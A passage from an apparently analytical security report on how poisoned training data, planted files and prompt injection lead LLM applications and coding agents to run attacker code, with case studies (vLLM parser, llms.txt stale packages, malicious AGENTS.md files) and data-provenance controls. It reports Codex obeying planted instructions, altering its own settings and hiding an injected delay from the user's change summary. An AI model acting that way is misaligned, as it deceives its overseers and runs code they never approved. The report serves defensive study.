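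Adding the missing check can be difficult. Ma and colleagues asked AI agents to repair known flaws, and one agent tried to fix the LlamaIndex flaw by rejecting queries that contained certain words. This also blocked harmless queries that used one of those words as a name. The framework's developers instead made the database refuse the dangerous operation. In a chat program called ChuanhuChatGPT, an agent disabled scripts in ordinary messages but missed messages that the program had already formatted. The actual fix cleaned every message when it was displayed.

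### The vLLM parser

A program can run model output as code even when its developers meant the program only to read it. vLLM is open-source software that runs a language model on a server and answers requests from applications. When the model calls a tool, it writes the call as text, and a parser in vLLM converts the text into values the application can use. Wiz's *CVE-2025-9141* reports that vLLM added a parser for Qwen3-Coder, a code-writing model, in July 2025.

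The parser had to work out what type of value each piece of text represented, since "5" could be a number or a character. Miggo, a security company, found that the parser first extracted the tool call from the model's output, and a second function then tried to convert each value to the right type. If the value wasn't of a standard type and wasn't valid JSON, a common format for structured data, the function passed it to eval.

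This works for harmless values, because eval can turn the text of a list into an actual list. But eval also runs any function calls in the text, so the parser could run code while reading a value.

The project's advisory, which OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2014* (2026) reproduces, confirms that this allowed RCE, but only if the server's operator had turned on tool calling and selected this parser, and the value's type was undefined or unrecognised. The flaw affected versions 0.10.0 and 0.10.1. According to Wiz, the project disclosed it and released a fix on August 20, 2025.

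The code ran on the server that hosted the model, while vLLM was still preparing the tool call for the application. An application that checked every tool call against a list of permitted ones would therefore have checked too late. The tool itself could be harmless, because the code ran when vLLM read the values in the call.

The advisory describes the attacker as a logged-in user who gets the model to put code in a tool call. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-9141* rates the flaw below critical because exploiting it requires valid credentials. Poisoned data would weaken that reasoning because the attacker wouldn't need an account. An ordinary logged-in user would send the request, and the code would come from a backdoor or a retrieved page. None of these sources describes such an attack. The poison would also have to make the model write a call in the right format, with the code in a field whose type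 vLLM didn't recognise.

### Code that runs at once and code that runs later

An evaluator, a shell or the vLLM parser runs the attacker's code moments after the model replies. In other routes the code runs later, which changes who could stop the attack and where the damage occurs.

Suppose a programmer accepts a function suggested by a coding assistant. A colleague reviews the change, and an automatic system builds and tests the program before the company installs it on its servers. If the function itself does something malicious, it may first run during the tests, on a programmer's laptop or a build server. If it only contains a security flaw, as with the poisoned code models, the attacker has to wait until the program is in use and then send input that exploits the flaw.

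A package installer may run an attacker's code almost immediately or after a long delay. An agent that installs whatever its code needs may take only seconds to run a package that an attacker chose. A programmer who adds the same package to a project's list of requirements may not run it until the next installation, and everyone else who installs the project will run it too.

Each stage of a delayed attack gives the company another chance to notice it, by scanning or reading the code or looking up the package. But the cause may be harder to trace afterwards. By the time the code runs, someone may have deleted the conversation with the model, and the program will look like the company's own approved work.

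Delayed execution also gets around limits on the assistant. A company might give its coding assistant no shell or network access so that it can't run anything. That would stop an immediate attack, but once the company accepted the assistant's code, the code could still be deployed to a public server with full network access.

### Products built to run commands

Some products run model-written commands because their users want them to. A coding agent, for example, is much less useful if it can't run the program it has just written. If poisoned data leads such an agent to run a harmful command, the software may have worked as its developers designed it to.

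One way to tell a flaw from a feature is to compare what the software can run with what its developers meant it to run. Liu and colleagues found that the Calculator tool in the Griptape framework ran model-written code without checking it. This is clearly a flaw, because a calculator isn't meant to run arbitrary programs. They reported the same behaviour in Lagent's PythonInterpreter and MetaGPT's DataInterpreter, both of which are meant to run code. They list an official vulnerability number for Lagent's tool but none for MetaGPT's.

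A product designed to run a model's commands can also have a flaw that lets an attacker run other commands. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe a server that lets models run commands for Amazon's cloud service through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect models to tools. The server handled text poorly, which let an attacker add an unrelated command to the end of a legitimate one. Fixing this would stop the added command, but wouldn't stop a poisoned model from choosing a harmful Amazon command.

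Vulnerability counts leave out part of the risk. Developers publish an advisory when software does something it shouldn't, and they may see no reason to publish one about an agent that runs commands by design. The operations assistant with an unchecked shell might never appear in a vulnerability database, even though an attacker needs no flaw beyond its design. The safety of these products depends on approval steps, sandboxes and limited permissions.

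### Early counts of flaws and exploited applications

Liu and colleagues did much of their work in 2023, using a tool they called LLMSmith. They found 20 vulnerabilities in the 11 frameworks. Nineteen allowed RCE, and one let an attacker read and write files. Framework developers confirmed 17 of the 20. According to the researchers' list, an attacker could trigger 17 of the 20 through a prompt. The other three required a crafted file or a request sent directly to the program, so they don't show that model output was dangerous.

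The researchers then tried to attack 51 public applications. They found 24 by searching GitHub for projects that used six of the vulnerable functions. The other 27 came mainly from online directories of AI applications, and their code wasn't available at first.

The attacks succeeded against 17 of the 51 applications. Sixteen allowed remote code execution (RCE), and one allowed a database attack. In 14, an attacker could open a lasting remote connection to the server, and in four of those, the attacker could gain full administrator rights.

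The researchers chose applications that were likely to be vulnerable, so their success rate of one in three can't be used to estimate the share of all LLM applications that were vulnerable at the time. They succeeded against 14 of the 24 applications they had found through vulnerable code, but only 3 of the other 27.

The rate also understates how weak the checks were. Of the 34 applications that resisted, 13 didn't work properly and 10 couldn't run code. Without those 23, the success rate rises to 17 of 28, or 61%. Only two of the 34 resisted because of how they ran the model's code. These figures describe early software, so they don't show how many current applications have the same flaws.

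### Recent counts

In a more recent count, Ma and colleagues separated flaws that depend on a model from ordinary flaws in AI software. They started with 230 open-source components listed by huntr, a site that pays people who find security flaws in AI software. Public databases held 2,888 distinct vulnerabilities in these components.

Five researchers read the records and worked out how each attack would proceed. They judged 2,772 of the flaws to be unrelated to LLMs. The remaining 116 make up a collection called LiLCVE, but attacks on only 41 of them depend on a model's output or decisions. The other 75 are conventional flaws in LLM software, such as a web request that lets an attacker read private files.

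| How the model takes part | Flaws |
|---|---|
| An evaluator runs code or an expression that the model wrote | 20 |
| A database runs a query that the model wrote | 7 |
| The model chooses a tool, or its values, for a privileged action | 7 |
| A page displays the model's output unsafely | 4 |
| A program parses or passes on the model's output unsafely | 3 |

Evaluators account for almost half of the 41. About half of the 41 were rated critical, the highest severity. The vLLM parser belongs in the table's last row. The table has no rows for package installers or for code that programmers accept from an assistant, although both can be dangerous. Merging a bad suggestion usually doesn't expose a flaw in the assistant that an advisory could describe.

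The 41 flaws are 1.4% of the 2,888, so most known vulnerabilities in these components have nothing to do with what a model writes. Unsafe use of model output may still be common in practice. The collection covers only reported flaws in open-source components, so it omits companies' private applications, where a developer may have connected a model to a shell in a few lines of code. The researchers also left out cases with too little evidence.

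A second source is GitHub's database of security advisories. In *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) searched it for LLM-related terms and found 295 advisories published between January 2025 and January 2026. They excluded 35 about software with little connection to LLMs and chose 100 of the remaining 260 at random. Two researchers assigned each to one or more of OWASP's 2025 risk categories.

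| OWASP category (2025) | Advisories out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Supply chain | 44 |
| Excessive agency | 20 |
| Prompt injection | 18 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 17 |
| Unbounded consumption | 17 |
| Improper output handling | 12 |
| Data and model poisoning | 7 |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | 1 |

The figures add up to more than 100 because 37 advisories had several labels. Of the 12 with improper output handling, 10 also involved prompt injection and 8 involved excessive agency. Seven had all three labels. In one case, an attacker's prompt influenced the values given to a tool, nothing checked them, and the software passed them on to be executed.

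Shifat and colleagues found only known kinds of coding error. Among the 295 advisories, the most common weakness was code injection, with 24 cases, followed by command injection and unsafe deserialization (rebuilding program objects from untrusted data), with 22 each. The advisories don't record whether a model took part in the attack, so the researchers had to judge that from the text.

These counts can't be added to Ma and colleagues' because both draw on GitHub's database and cover some of the same period. Neither set of counts can be used to estimate what share of applications in use is vulnerable, because that would take a random sample that includes private applications.

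### An experiment with one vulnerable application

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian's August 2026 study examines how classic web flaws appear in LLM applications. It covers eight kinds of attack, including those on databases, browsers and template engines. Five have documented examples, and the researchers constructed the other three by analogy. They left out code injection because it falls outside the classic web flaws they studied.

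They tested only one of the eight, in which an attacker gets a server to send requests to addresses that outsiders can't reach. They built a deliberately vulnerable ticket-selling application and tried seven models in it, with ten attempts per attack. Success required the application to act on an address the attacker had supplied, but not to run the attacker's code.

The results depended heavily on the model, even with the same unsafe application. Four attacks typed into the chat succeeded in all 40 attempts with Llama 3.3 70B and in none with GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.6. A developer who tested the application with only GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.6 might have concluded that it was safe. Each set of ten attempts took place in a single conversation, so an early refusal may have made later refusals more likely.

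In a fifth attack, the attacker planted instructions in a concert review, and the model read them when another user asked about the concert. This is data poisoning as well as prompt injection. The attack worked in 6 of 10 attempts with Llama, 5 of 10 with GPT-oss 120B and none with the other five models.

The researchers then added a list of permitted addresses to the model's standing instructions and told it to refuse all others. This stopped every attack typed into the chat. The planted review failed with GPT-oss but succeeded in all 10 attempts with Llama. The researchers had also changed the review to claim that the list now included the attacker's address, so the list itself may not have made Llama more vulnerable. Still, the result shows why a list in a prompt can't replace one that the application enforces.

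### Whether the same flaws work for poisoned models

Most of these demonstrations used prompt injection, often typed directly into the application. They are still relevant to poisoning, because an evaluator receives only the model's output and runs the same code the same way, whether a typed prompt, a poisoned document or a backdoor produced it.

To check whether a repair worked, Ma and colleagues fed prewritten harmful outputs to the software without running a model. They kept only tests in which the attack worked on the vulnerable version and failed on the repaired one. The flaws therefore don't depend on how the harmful output arose. But the tests can't show how likely a poisoned model is to write output that triggers the flaws, because the researchers supplied the outputs.

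An attacker who types prompts can adjust them after each reply, which is an important advantage in getting that output right. The LLMSmith researchers could do this as they tested applications in stages. They began with a simple sum. Because some applications returned plausible but made-up results without running any code, they then asked for results that a model can't easily work out alone, such as a scrambled value calculated from random text. Next they tried harmless system commands, and only then a network connection.

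Someone who poisons training data must choose the payload in advance, perhaps without knowing which application will use the model. A shell command usually fails in a Python evaluator, and a payload would have affected vLLM only if the model put suitable code in the right part of a tool call. A general shell command, like the payload in Hu and colleagues' experiment, suits the many agents that have a terminal. The attacker would need to know much more to exploit an unusual parser.

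Poisoning can be easier in other respects. Of the 16 applications where Liu and colleagues achieved RCE, seven required prompts that overcame the model's instructions or refusals. An attacker wouldn't need such prompts for a model with a reliable backdoor, because it has already been trained to write the payload. Attacks on three other applications failed because the applications restricted what users could type. Those restrictions wouldn't necessarily stop a poisoned page, since its payload doesn't pass through the user's text box.

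Two of the 16 also required code that could get around restrictions on the evaluator. A poisoned model's payload would need to do the same, even though the attacker may never have seen those restrictions.

The Amazon command server is one of the few cases that links planted data to a running command. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian explain that an attacker could hide instructions in a file in a code repository. When a programmer includes the file in a request to a coding assistant, the model may add the attacker's command to an otherwise normal tool call, and the server runs it on the programmer's machine. The attack starts with a poisoned document rather than poisoned training data.

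None of the 100 advisories in Shifat and colleagues' sample is labelled as both poisoning and either improper output handling or excessive agency. This is weak evidence that these combinations are rare. The sample has only 7 cases of poisoning and 12 of improper output handling, so those two labels would fail to overlap about 40% of the time by chance. Advisories also describe flaws in the software, and an attacker who poisoned the model could exploit a flaw that its reporter had tested only with a prompt.

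## The conditions for success, tested on reported cases

An attack that starts with planted data ends in remote code execution only if all five of these conditions hold:

1. The poison enters a training set, or a store the model reads from, and survives any cleaning.
2. Something activates it. A request has to contain the backdoor's trigger, or the application has to retrieve the poisoned document.
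3. The model gives the output the attacker intended.
4. The output reaches a sink, and no independent check stops it on the way.
5. The process that runs the code has permissions that make the code matter.

These conditions are the four links of the attack chain, with the second split into activation and output because the two can fail separately. In the CodePoisonRAG tests, for example, every poisoned item reached the model, but the models didn't always reproduce the flaw.

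In poisoning experiments, researchers usually measure one or two of these conditions and set up the rest in advance. Three cases from 2025 and 2026 involve commercial coding agents, and in two of them the attack reached real companies' machines.

### Stale names in files written for agents

Some companies publish a file called llms.txt on their websites that gives AI agents a short guide to the site or product. For a software product, the guide often includes installation commands, so that an agent can start work without reading the full documentation.

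According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code*, the Israeli startup Pandex checked 8,565 of these files and found 237 references that no longer led anywhere. Some named software packages that had disappeared, moved or never existed, and others were expired web addresses.

Schneier (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks*, quotes a press report with slightly different figures. It describes a scan of 6,214 domains belonging to defence contractors, Fortune 500 companies and large technology firms, which found 8,265 files, and unregistered names on 120 sites. Xakep's *Ошибки в llms.txt вынуждают Claude, Codex и Hermes запускать чужой код* (2026) counts 227 references. Both versions give about one stale reference for every 36 files.

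Anyone can claim an unregistered package name. The researchers registered a handful of these names and published harmless packages that contacted a server they ran. Tom's Hardware reports that the first contact came after four minutes. Within an hour, a machine at a Fortune 500 company had made contact, and a few dozen more followed from other large companies and startups. The packages also recorded which programs had started each installation. These records showed that coding agents were involved, including Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Nous Research's Hermes.

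This is strong evidence that agents on company machines will install packages named in a vendor's file. Pandex couldn't calculate a success rate, because it could count the packages that ran but not the agents that read a stale reference and ignored it.

In a separate test, Pandex asked agents to build and run a project with a vendor's software, using all of the vendor's documentation. The request didn't mention llms.txt or include a link. Two GPT-5 models, Luna and Sol, ran the researchers' package at least 90% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.8 on medium effort ran it 30% of the time. But the request steered the agents towards the documentation, so these rates are probably higher than they would be if the agents had decided for themselves what to read.

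Agents may never read most llms.txt files, so instructions planted in them would have no effect. Common Crawl cites a study of 137,210 domains by Ahrefs, a web traffic analysis company, which found that nothing ever requested 97% of these files. Software documentation may be an exception. webhosting.today's *the file nobody watches* (2026) explains that the format is meant for an agent to fetch the file when someone asks about the company. A coding agent that needs installation instructions has a similar reason to fetch it.

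At least one real attacker had the same idea as Pandex. Clerk, which sells software for managing user logins, had a command in its file that named a package missing from npm, the main public library of JavaScript packages. Xakep reports that an unknown person registered the name and uploaded malware under it. Clerk corrected the file after the researchers warned it. The company said agents that took the program from one of Clerk's own packages were safe, but others could have installed the malware.

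### Whether a claimed name is poisoned data

Nobody planted anything in these files. Alon Hertz, one of the researchers, contrasts the problem with prompt injection in a passage that a reader quotes under Schneier's post. He explains that the instruction can be harmless and come from a real company, and that the danger begins later, when someone else claims the abandoned name.

An attacker's registering a package name doesn't count as data poisoning either, because it doesn't change the model's output. The model writes the same installation command before and after the registration, and only what the command fetches changes. A person who followed the vendor's instructions by hand would get the same malware.

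An agent that copies the command from the vendor's file has already chosen the package before it sees anything the attacker wrote. A package registry is also a store, and the attacker did plant a package in it. That would matter if the agent installed the package because of what it read in the description.

When an attacker claims an expired web address, whether the attack is poisoning depends on how the address is used. If an agent downloads a program from it and runs it, this is not poisoning, as with the package. If the agent reads a page there as documentation, it is poisoning, because the attacker is writing part of the model's input. The expired addresses that Carlini and colleagues found in training datasets are a case of poisoning for the same reason.

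The distinction matters most to a company that relies on cleaning its data. A reviewer who read Clerk's file before anyone claimed the name would have found a mistake but no malicious text, and the file didn't change when the attack began. The distinction matters much less for the other four conditions, because an agent that installs whatever a trusted page names would presumably also install a package that an attacker had written into that page.

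### An instruction file on a customer's machine

Developers can put a text file called AGENTS.md in a project folder to give coding agents instructions, such as how to run the tests. On October 22, 2026, the security company Forever Security reported a malicious AGENTS.md file on a customer's computer, according to Mynavi News' *CodexとClaude Codeに攻撃の恐れ、悪意ある指示ファイルで不正コード実行* (2026). Forever's software had stopped the customer's coding agent from installing a malicious npm package. The researchers traced the install instruction to the file, which was in the Downloads folder, where the agent was working.

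Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) reports that the file looked like ordinary engineering guidelines and that nobody knew how it had got there. TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* explains that the researchers assume a browser saved it from a compromised website. This is plausible because a website can save a file to Downloads without a click. Operating systems make the user approve a downloaded program before it runs, but they don't do this for plain text. Forever reproduced this step with a test page, which proves that the route works but not that this attacker used it.

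Forever then tried the attack in an isolated virtual machine. In more than 90% of attempts, Codex followed the file's instructions before it started on the user's task. Most of these tests used a harmless stand-in that opened a calculator, and the researchers ran the real package only once. Codex follows such a file only in a trusted folder, but the Downloads folder becomes trusted once the user has worked there.

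Codex also changed its own settings for the whole computer. Every later session then ran the attacker's command, whichever project the user opened, so deleting the file would not have ended the attack.

Claude Code was harder to manipulate. The researchers wrote a different file for it, which about half the time led the agent to send its requests through a server they controlled. Each request carried the user's login token, which let the researchers take over the account without running any code on the victim's machine. Their server could also pose as the model and send back commands, which led to code running within the same session in about a fifth of tests.

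These rates come from a company that sells protection against such attacks, and Help Net Security doesn't give the number of trials. According to Forever's data, about half of its customers sometimes run a coding agent in the Downloads folder, and Clubic's *Codex et Claude Code peuvent être piégés par un fichier* reports more than 1,300 starts of Claude Code from there. Since only one file was reported despite so many opportunities, the first condition seems to have been the main limit on this attack.

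The first three conditions held on the customer's machine. The fourth failed because a separate program checked the installation and blocked it. The file was poisoned data because someone had apparently planted it where an agent would read it, and it was also a prompt injection because it gave the agent instructions.

### NVIDIA's Codex finding and OpenAI's reply

NVIDIA had tested an attack through AGENTS.md more than a year earlier. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes how its AI Red Team, which looks for weaknesses by attacking systems, built a small program that used a malicious library. A developer asked Codex to change the program's greeting, and the attack went as follows:

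1. Codex started the task in an isolated environment with its internet access turned off.
2. The build step ran the malicious library. The library detected that it was in a Codex environment and wrote a new AGENTS.md file.
3. Codex read the file and followed it. It added a five-minute delay to the program and left the greeting unchanged.
4. Codex also added a comment asking AI tools not to mention the delay. The summary of the proposed change left it out.

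The delay was a harmless substitute for a more damaging change. NVIDIA suggests attackers could use the same route to run code during automatic checks of proposed changes, but didn't demonstrate this.

NVIDIA reported the finding on July 1, 2025. OpenAI asked whether reviewers would see the change and how much the attack added to the risk from an ordinary compromised dependency (a dependency is outside code that a program relies on). On August 19, OpenAI concluded that the attack doesn't significantly raise that risk and said it planned no changes. NVIDIA calls this a fair assessment, because the attacker's library was already running code.

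OpenAI was right about the program that NVIDIA tested. The malicious library was part of the finished program and would run wherever a company installed that program, so the attacker could have put harmful code directly in the library. Anyone who read the changed code, not just the summary, would also have seen the delay.

The reply is less convincing for a dependency that runs only while a company builds or tests its software. Such a dependency may be confined to an environment with no network and nothing worth stealing, but it could use the agent to add code to the product itself. That code would remain after the company removed the dependency.

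It also doesn't apply when the attacker can supply the instruction file without a malicious dependency. Waizman (2026), in *OpenAI Codex injection in AGENTS.md*, points out that an attacker can put a malicious line in a public repository and wait. He found that Codex, in a mode that runs unattended, carried out such instructions before starting on the user's request. In the Downloads case, a text file was enough. Unlike NVIDIA's attacker, those attackers had no code running until the agent ran it for them. OpenAI's reply is therefore a sound judgement of one report, but it would be a poor reason to treat instruction files as low risk.

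### How far each case goes

In the table below, "measured" means someone observed the condition holding, and "assumed" means the researchers arranged it or took it for granted. "Absent" means the case had no such step or the attack stopped before reaching it. The row on edited weights refers to Mada's altered models.

| Case | 1. Entry | 2. Activation | 3. Output | 4. Unchecked sink | 5. Permissions |
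|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining backdoor (Hu and colleagues) | Assumed | Assumed | Measured | Assumed | Assumed |
| CodePoisonRAG | Assumed | Measured | Measured | Assumed | Assumed |
| LLMSmith (Liu and colleagues) | Absent | Absent | Measured | Measured | Measured |
| Edited weights | Absent | Assumed | Measured | Assumed | Assumed |
| llms.txt | Absent | Measured | Measured | Measured | Partly measured |
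| AGENTS.md, customer's machine | Measured | Measured | Measured | Absent | Absent |
| AGENTS.md, Forever's tests | Measured | Assumed | Measured | Measured | Measured |
| NVIDIA's Codex test | Assumed | Measured | Measured | Absent | Absent |

Hu and colleagues measured whether the backdoor survived later training, which counts towards the third condition, but they put the poison into the corpus themselves. An attacker who edits a model's weights doesn't have to get data into anyone's training set, but does have to persuade someone to use the altered model. Pandex's packages could contact an outside server, so they had network access, but they did nothing else that would show how much damage an attacker could have done.

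No case measures all five conditions, and none of the cases that starts with poisoned training data measures the last two. Combining rows to fill these gaps would be a mistake without further evidence, because each condition depends on the ones before it. For example, the fixed shell command from the first row's backdoor might well have failed in the many exploited applications in the third row that expected Python.

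### The chance of success over many encounters

Call each occasion on which an application could act on the poison an encounter. If C₁ to C₅ are the five conditions, the chance that one encounter succeeds is

p = P(C₁) × P(C₂ | C₁) × P(C₃ | C₁, C₂) × P(C₄ | C₁, C₂, C₃) × P(C₅ | C₁, C₂, C₃, C₄)

The vertical bar means "given", so each probability assumes that the earlier conditions have held. If the five values were 0.5, 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8 (numbers invented for illustration), their product would be 0.02, or one success in 50 encounters.

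An attacker usually needs only one success. Over n independent encounters, the chance of at least one is

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Independence would be a reasonable assumption if, for example, the attacker targeted 500 unrelated companies, each with its own store and model. The table gives results for n = 500.

| p | Average number of successes | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
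| 0.02 | 10 | Over 99.9% |
| 0.01 | 5 | 99.3% |
| 0.002 | 1 | 63% |
| 0.0002 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 0 | 0 | 0% |

Halving any one of the five probabilities lowers p from 0.02 to 0.01. The attacker needs only one success, and the chance of getting at least one barely changes when the expected number falls from ten to five. If p fell tenfold, the attacker would still be more likely than not to succeed at least once. Halving p still helps the targets as a group, since half as many of them suffer an attack.

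The same reasoning applies to choosing a more cautious model. In Pandex's test, Claude Opus 4.8 ran the package about a third as often as the most compliant models. But an attack with a 30% chance of success per encounter has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent encounters.

A check that never fails makes one factor zero, so p is zero however many encounters there are. The application with three fixed values comes close to this, because none of the model's text can reach a shell. A check that stops 99% of the harmful outputs that would otherwise get through lowers p to 0.0002, which still gives the attacker a 9.5% chance of success over 500 encounters and 63% over 5,000.

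Even that calculation assumes that the check fails at random, which is rarely true. A fixed rule always gives the same result for the same command, so an attacker who finds a command that the rule allows can get past the check every time, rather than 1% of the time.

Encounters often depend on each other in other ways too. Suppose all 500 requests go to one company's assistant. The poison is either in that company's store or it isn't, so the first condition is settled once and not 500 times. With the same illustrative values, the other four conditions multiply to 0.04, and the chance of at least one success is

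0.5 × [1 − (1 − 0.04)⁵⁰⁰] ≈ 50%

The formula for independent encounters gives over 99.9% with the same average p. The expected number of successes is still ten, but there is now an even chance of none or about 20. This dependence makes the attack more likely to fail completely, but more damaging when it succeeds. The same happens on a larger scale when many companies use one model, because a backdoor that survives the model's training exposes all of them.

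Hu and colleagues' rare trigger is a real example of dependence, since it produced the payload repeatedly on some requests and never on others.

One encounter can also change the chance that later ones succeed. Forever's blocked installation led to an investigation, and a company that finds a planted file can delete it, which makes later successes less likely. Codex's altered settings made them more likely, because after one success the attacker's command ran in every later session.

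### Whether prompt injection is cheaper

An attacker who can get a coding agent to read a text file has little reason to poison training data. The Hacker News' *Top AI Agents Built to Catch Malicious Code Can Be Tricked* (2026) describes a demonstration in which the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, planted a few files in an open-source library. When someone asked Claude Code or Codex to check the library for security problems, the agent ran the attacker's program.

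The researchers wrote the planted text for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and it worked without changes on Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The AI Now Institute notes that the attack works on a standard installation, but only if the user has turned on a mode in which the agent approves its own commands. In some runs, the newer models detected that the program didn't match its supposed source code but still ran it.

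Hu and colleagues' strongest attack needed about 500,000 documents, all in the corpus before training began. Someone who plants text for an agent to read can instead buy the same product as the victim, test the text on it and correct the text the same day. Paxton-Fear's experiment cost less than $100, which suggests that poisoning a fine-tuned model can also be cheap, but the attacker must then get people to use the model.

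The text planted in AI Now's demonstration is poisoned data in the broad sense, so the useful comparison is between text an agent reads while running and text a model learns from.

| | Text an agent reads in use | Text a model learns from |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker needs | A way to write to a page or file that the agent will read | Enough documents in a corpus, or control of the fine-tuning |
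| How long the attack takes | Until an agent next reads the text | Until a developer trains the model and a company adopts it |
| How the attacker can test it | On the victim's own choice of product | On a substitute model |
| Who is exposed | Anyone whose agent reads the text | Anyone who uses the model and supplies the trigger |
| What ends it | Removing the text and anything it changed | Replacing or successfully repairing the model |

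Poisoned training data can reach more people than a poisoned file. The AGENTS.md file threatened people who ran an agent in one folder on one computer, while a backdoor in a popular model would be present in every application built on it. But Hu and colleagues' ordinary trigger contained one company's name, and an attacker targeting one company gains little from having the backdoor in other companies' applications. To attack many organisations, an attacker needs a trigger that many of them supply, which also gives more people a chance to notice the backdoor.

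A backdoor is also harder to remove than a planted document, but a company can get rid of it by switching to a new model, unless the developer trained that model on the same documents. Planted text can also have lasting effects, as it did when it altered Codex's settings.

The lack of contact with the victim may be the most important difference. Forever could trace the attempted installation to a file. If a backdoor had produced the same command after an engineer typed an ordinary path, the investigators would have found only a normal request and a strange answer. The attack would still leave some evidence, since a payload that downloads a script contains a server's address. An attacker who uses a rare trigger loses much of the advantage of avoiding contact, because they have to plant the trigger where the agent will read it.

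Attackers may not need to persuade a model. Claiming a stale package name costs almost nothing, and the vendor has already written the instruction to install it. Google Cloud describes a malicious settings file for a code editor. The file led people who opened a project folder to download and run an attacker's code. A Mandiant security analyst confirmed that the file was malicious, and security engines had failed to detect it for several days.

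The cost objection is therefore convincing for most attackers today, and it is consistent with the real attacks described here, which relied on what agents read in use. It is weakest for an organisation whose agents read only internal pages that outsiders can't edit. An attacker can't easily inject text there, but the organisation still uses a model trained on the public web. To exploit that, the attacker would need a trigger that the staff supply themselves. If the organisation also blocks outgoing connections, the payload would have to work without an outside server.

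## Controls on data and models

A company or its model's developer can try to keep poisoned data out of the training set and any data store the model reads. They can also check the finished model for a backdoor. These controls act on the first three conditions for a successful attack: entry, activation and output.

| Control | Condition it attacks | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance records, signed dataset versions | Entry | Control of the data from collection to training |
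| Source selection, filtering | Entry | A way to tell poison from ordinary text |
| Write permissions, review before storage | Entry | Someone who can judge new entries |
| Source labels | Activation | An application that enforces them |
| Reading documents separately | Output | Several documents that answer the same question |
| Behavioural tests, trigger search | Output, because the company can reject the model | Access to the model, and to its files for a trigger search |
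| Weight comparison | Output, because the company can reject the model | A trusted copy of the original |

### Records and signatures for training data

A provenance record lists where a document came from and who has changed it since. *AI Data Security* (2025), written by the NSA and other American, Australian, New Zealand and British agencies, recommends keeping these records in a signed ledger that people can add to but not rewrite. This would prevent anyone from altering the data unnoticed.

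A developer can use hashes to check that a dataset is still the version they chose. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and even a tiny change to the file produces a different code. Whoever approves the dataset signs it, and the developer checks the signature before each training run. If the check fails, the NSA advises stopping the run and auditing the whole database.

Hashes work well against an attacker who buys expired domains that a dataset still links to and replaces the pages. If the curator publishes a hash of each item, the downloader can discard any item that has changed. The US standards agency NIST (2025) recommends this check in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. The NSA estimates that buying enough domains for effective poisoning costs roughly $1,000 in many cases and as little as $60 in some.

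A matching hash shows only that a document hasn't changed. A document that was already poisoned when the curator collected it will pass every later check. Wikipedia, for example, publishes snapshots at known times, and an attacker who edits pages just before a snapshot may get the changes included before anyone reverts them. The NSA cites an analysis in which attackers could poison as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia this way. Signing such a snapshot would preserve the bad edits. The NSA suggests collecting the pages in a random order, or freezing edits long enough for reviewers to check them.

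Records also help after someone discovers poisoned data, because the developer can use them to find everything else from the same source and every model trained on it. Removing the poison from those models is expensive. NIST, writing about requests to delete personal data, describes the exact method as retraining from scratch or from a saved earlier version. Cheaper adjustments give weaker guarantees. OWASP recommends keeping information from users in a vector database, which a company can correct without retraining. This makes poison easier to remove, but the company must also protect the database.

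### Choosing and filtering sources

Source selection limits who can write to the training set. It is most practical for fine-tuning, where the dataset is small and a few bad examples can matter. Paxton-Fear needed only ten examples. Pretraining takes far more text than anyone can vet. NIST cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters may need 11 trillion tokens, which is why developers collect text from so many sources.

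For crawled web pages, the NSA suggests relying on consensus. In its example, a developer trusts an image's caption only if the two appear together on many websites, so an attacker would have to poison many of them. Graf and colleagues' work on planted comments casts doubt on this defence, since comment sections let one person post the same claim on thousands of unrelated sites.

A filter tries to remove poison that has already arrived. Suppose an attack needs m poisoned documents and the attacker plants N. To stop it, the filter has to leave fewer than m, so

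share removed > 1 − m/N

Souly and colleagues found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor models of several sizes. With m = 250, the filter would need to perform as follows.

| Documents planted | Share the filter must remove |
|---|---|
| 2,500 | More than 90% |
| 25,000 | More than 99% |
| 250,000 | More than 99.9% |

If the attacker plants ten times as many documents, the filter can miss only a tenth as large a share of them and still stop the attack. But the figure of 250 comes from a gibberish payload. A command seems to need more documents, though nobody knows the right value of m for one. A filter might therefore stop a command attack while missing a much larger share of the poisoned documents.

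The calculation also treats the filter's success rate as fixed. But an attacker who obtains the filter can test documents on it and plant only those that pass. Documents with similar wording also tend to pass or fail together, so a filter that catches one style of poison may miss another completely.

False alarms are less of a problem when nobody has to read the flagged documents. In a corpus of 100 million documents with 2,500 poisoned ones, a filter that removes 95% of the poisoned documents and 1% of the clean ones would leave 125 poisoned documents, fewer than 250. It would also remove about a million clean documents, which the developer could probably spare. But only about one in 420 removed documents would be poisoned, so a team reviewing them by hand would spend nearly all its time on clean ones.

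The NSA calls filtering at this scale "a best-effort endeavor", and NIST says that finding poison in a large corpus "may be very difficult". The NSA also recommends adding clean data to "outnumber" the poison when there are few poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues' results count against this advice, because adding clean text doesn't reduce the number of poisoned documents. Clean documents that contradict the attacker's association might do more, but developers would need to know the association to write them.

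### Protecting a store or a memory

Write permissions are the simplest way to control what enters a retrieval store. The company with the operations assistant could let only a few engineers edit maintenance pages and keep public forum posts in a separate index. An attacker who steals one of those engineers' accounts could still edit the pages. An assistant's memory needs a similar rule. An application might save notes only from its user's messages, not from web pages, though the assistant would then lose useful information from those pages.

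Source labels show who could have written each passage, so the application can limit retrieval to reviewed passages only when the answer might lead to a command. The application has to enforce this limit itself, because a model may ignore a label in its input.

Labels are harder to maintain in a memory, where one note may summarise several sources. To be safe, the program could give each note the least trusted label of anything the model read in that session. But if the model read even one public web page, every note from the session would then be labelled untrusted, which could make much of the memory unusable.

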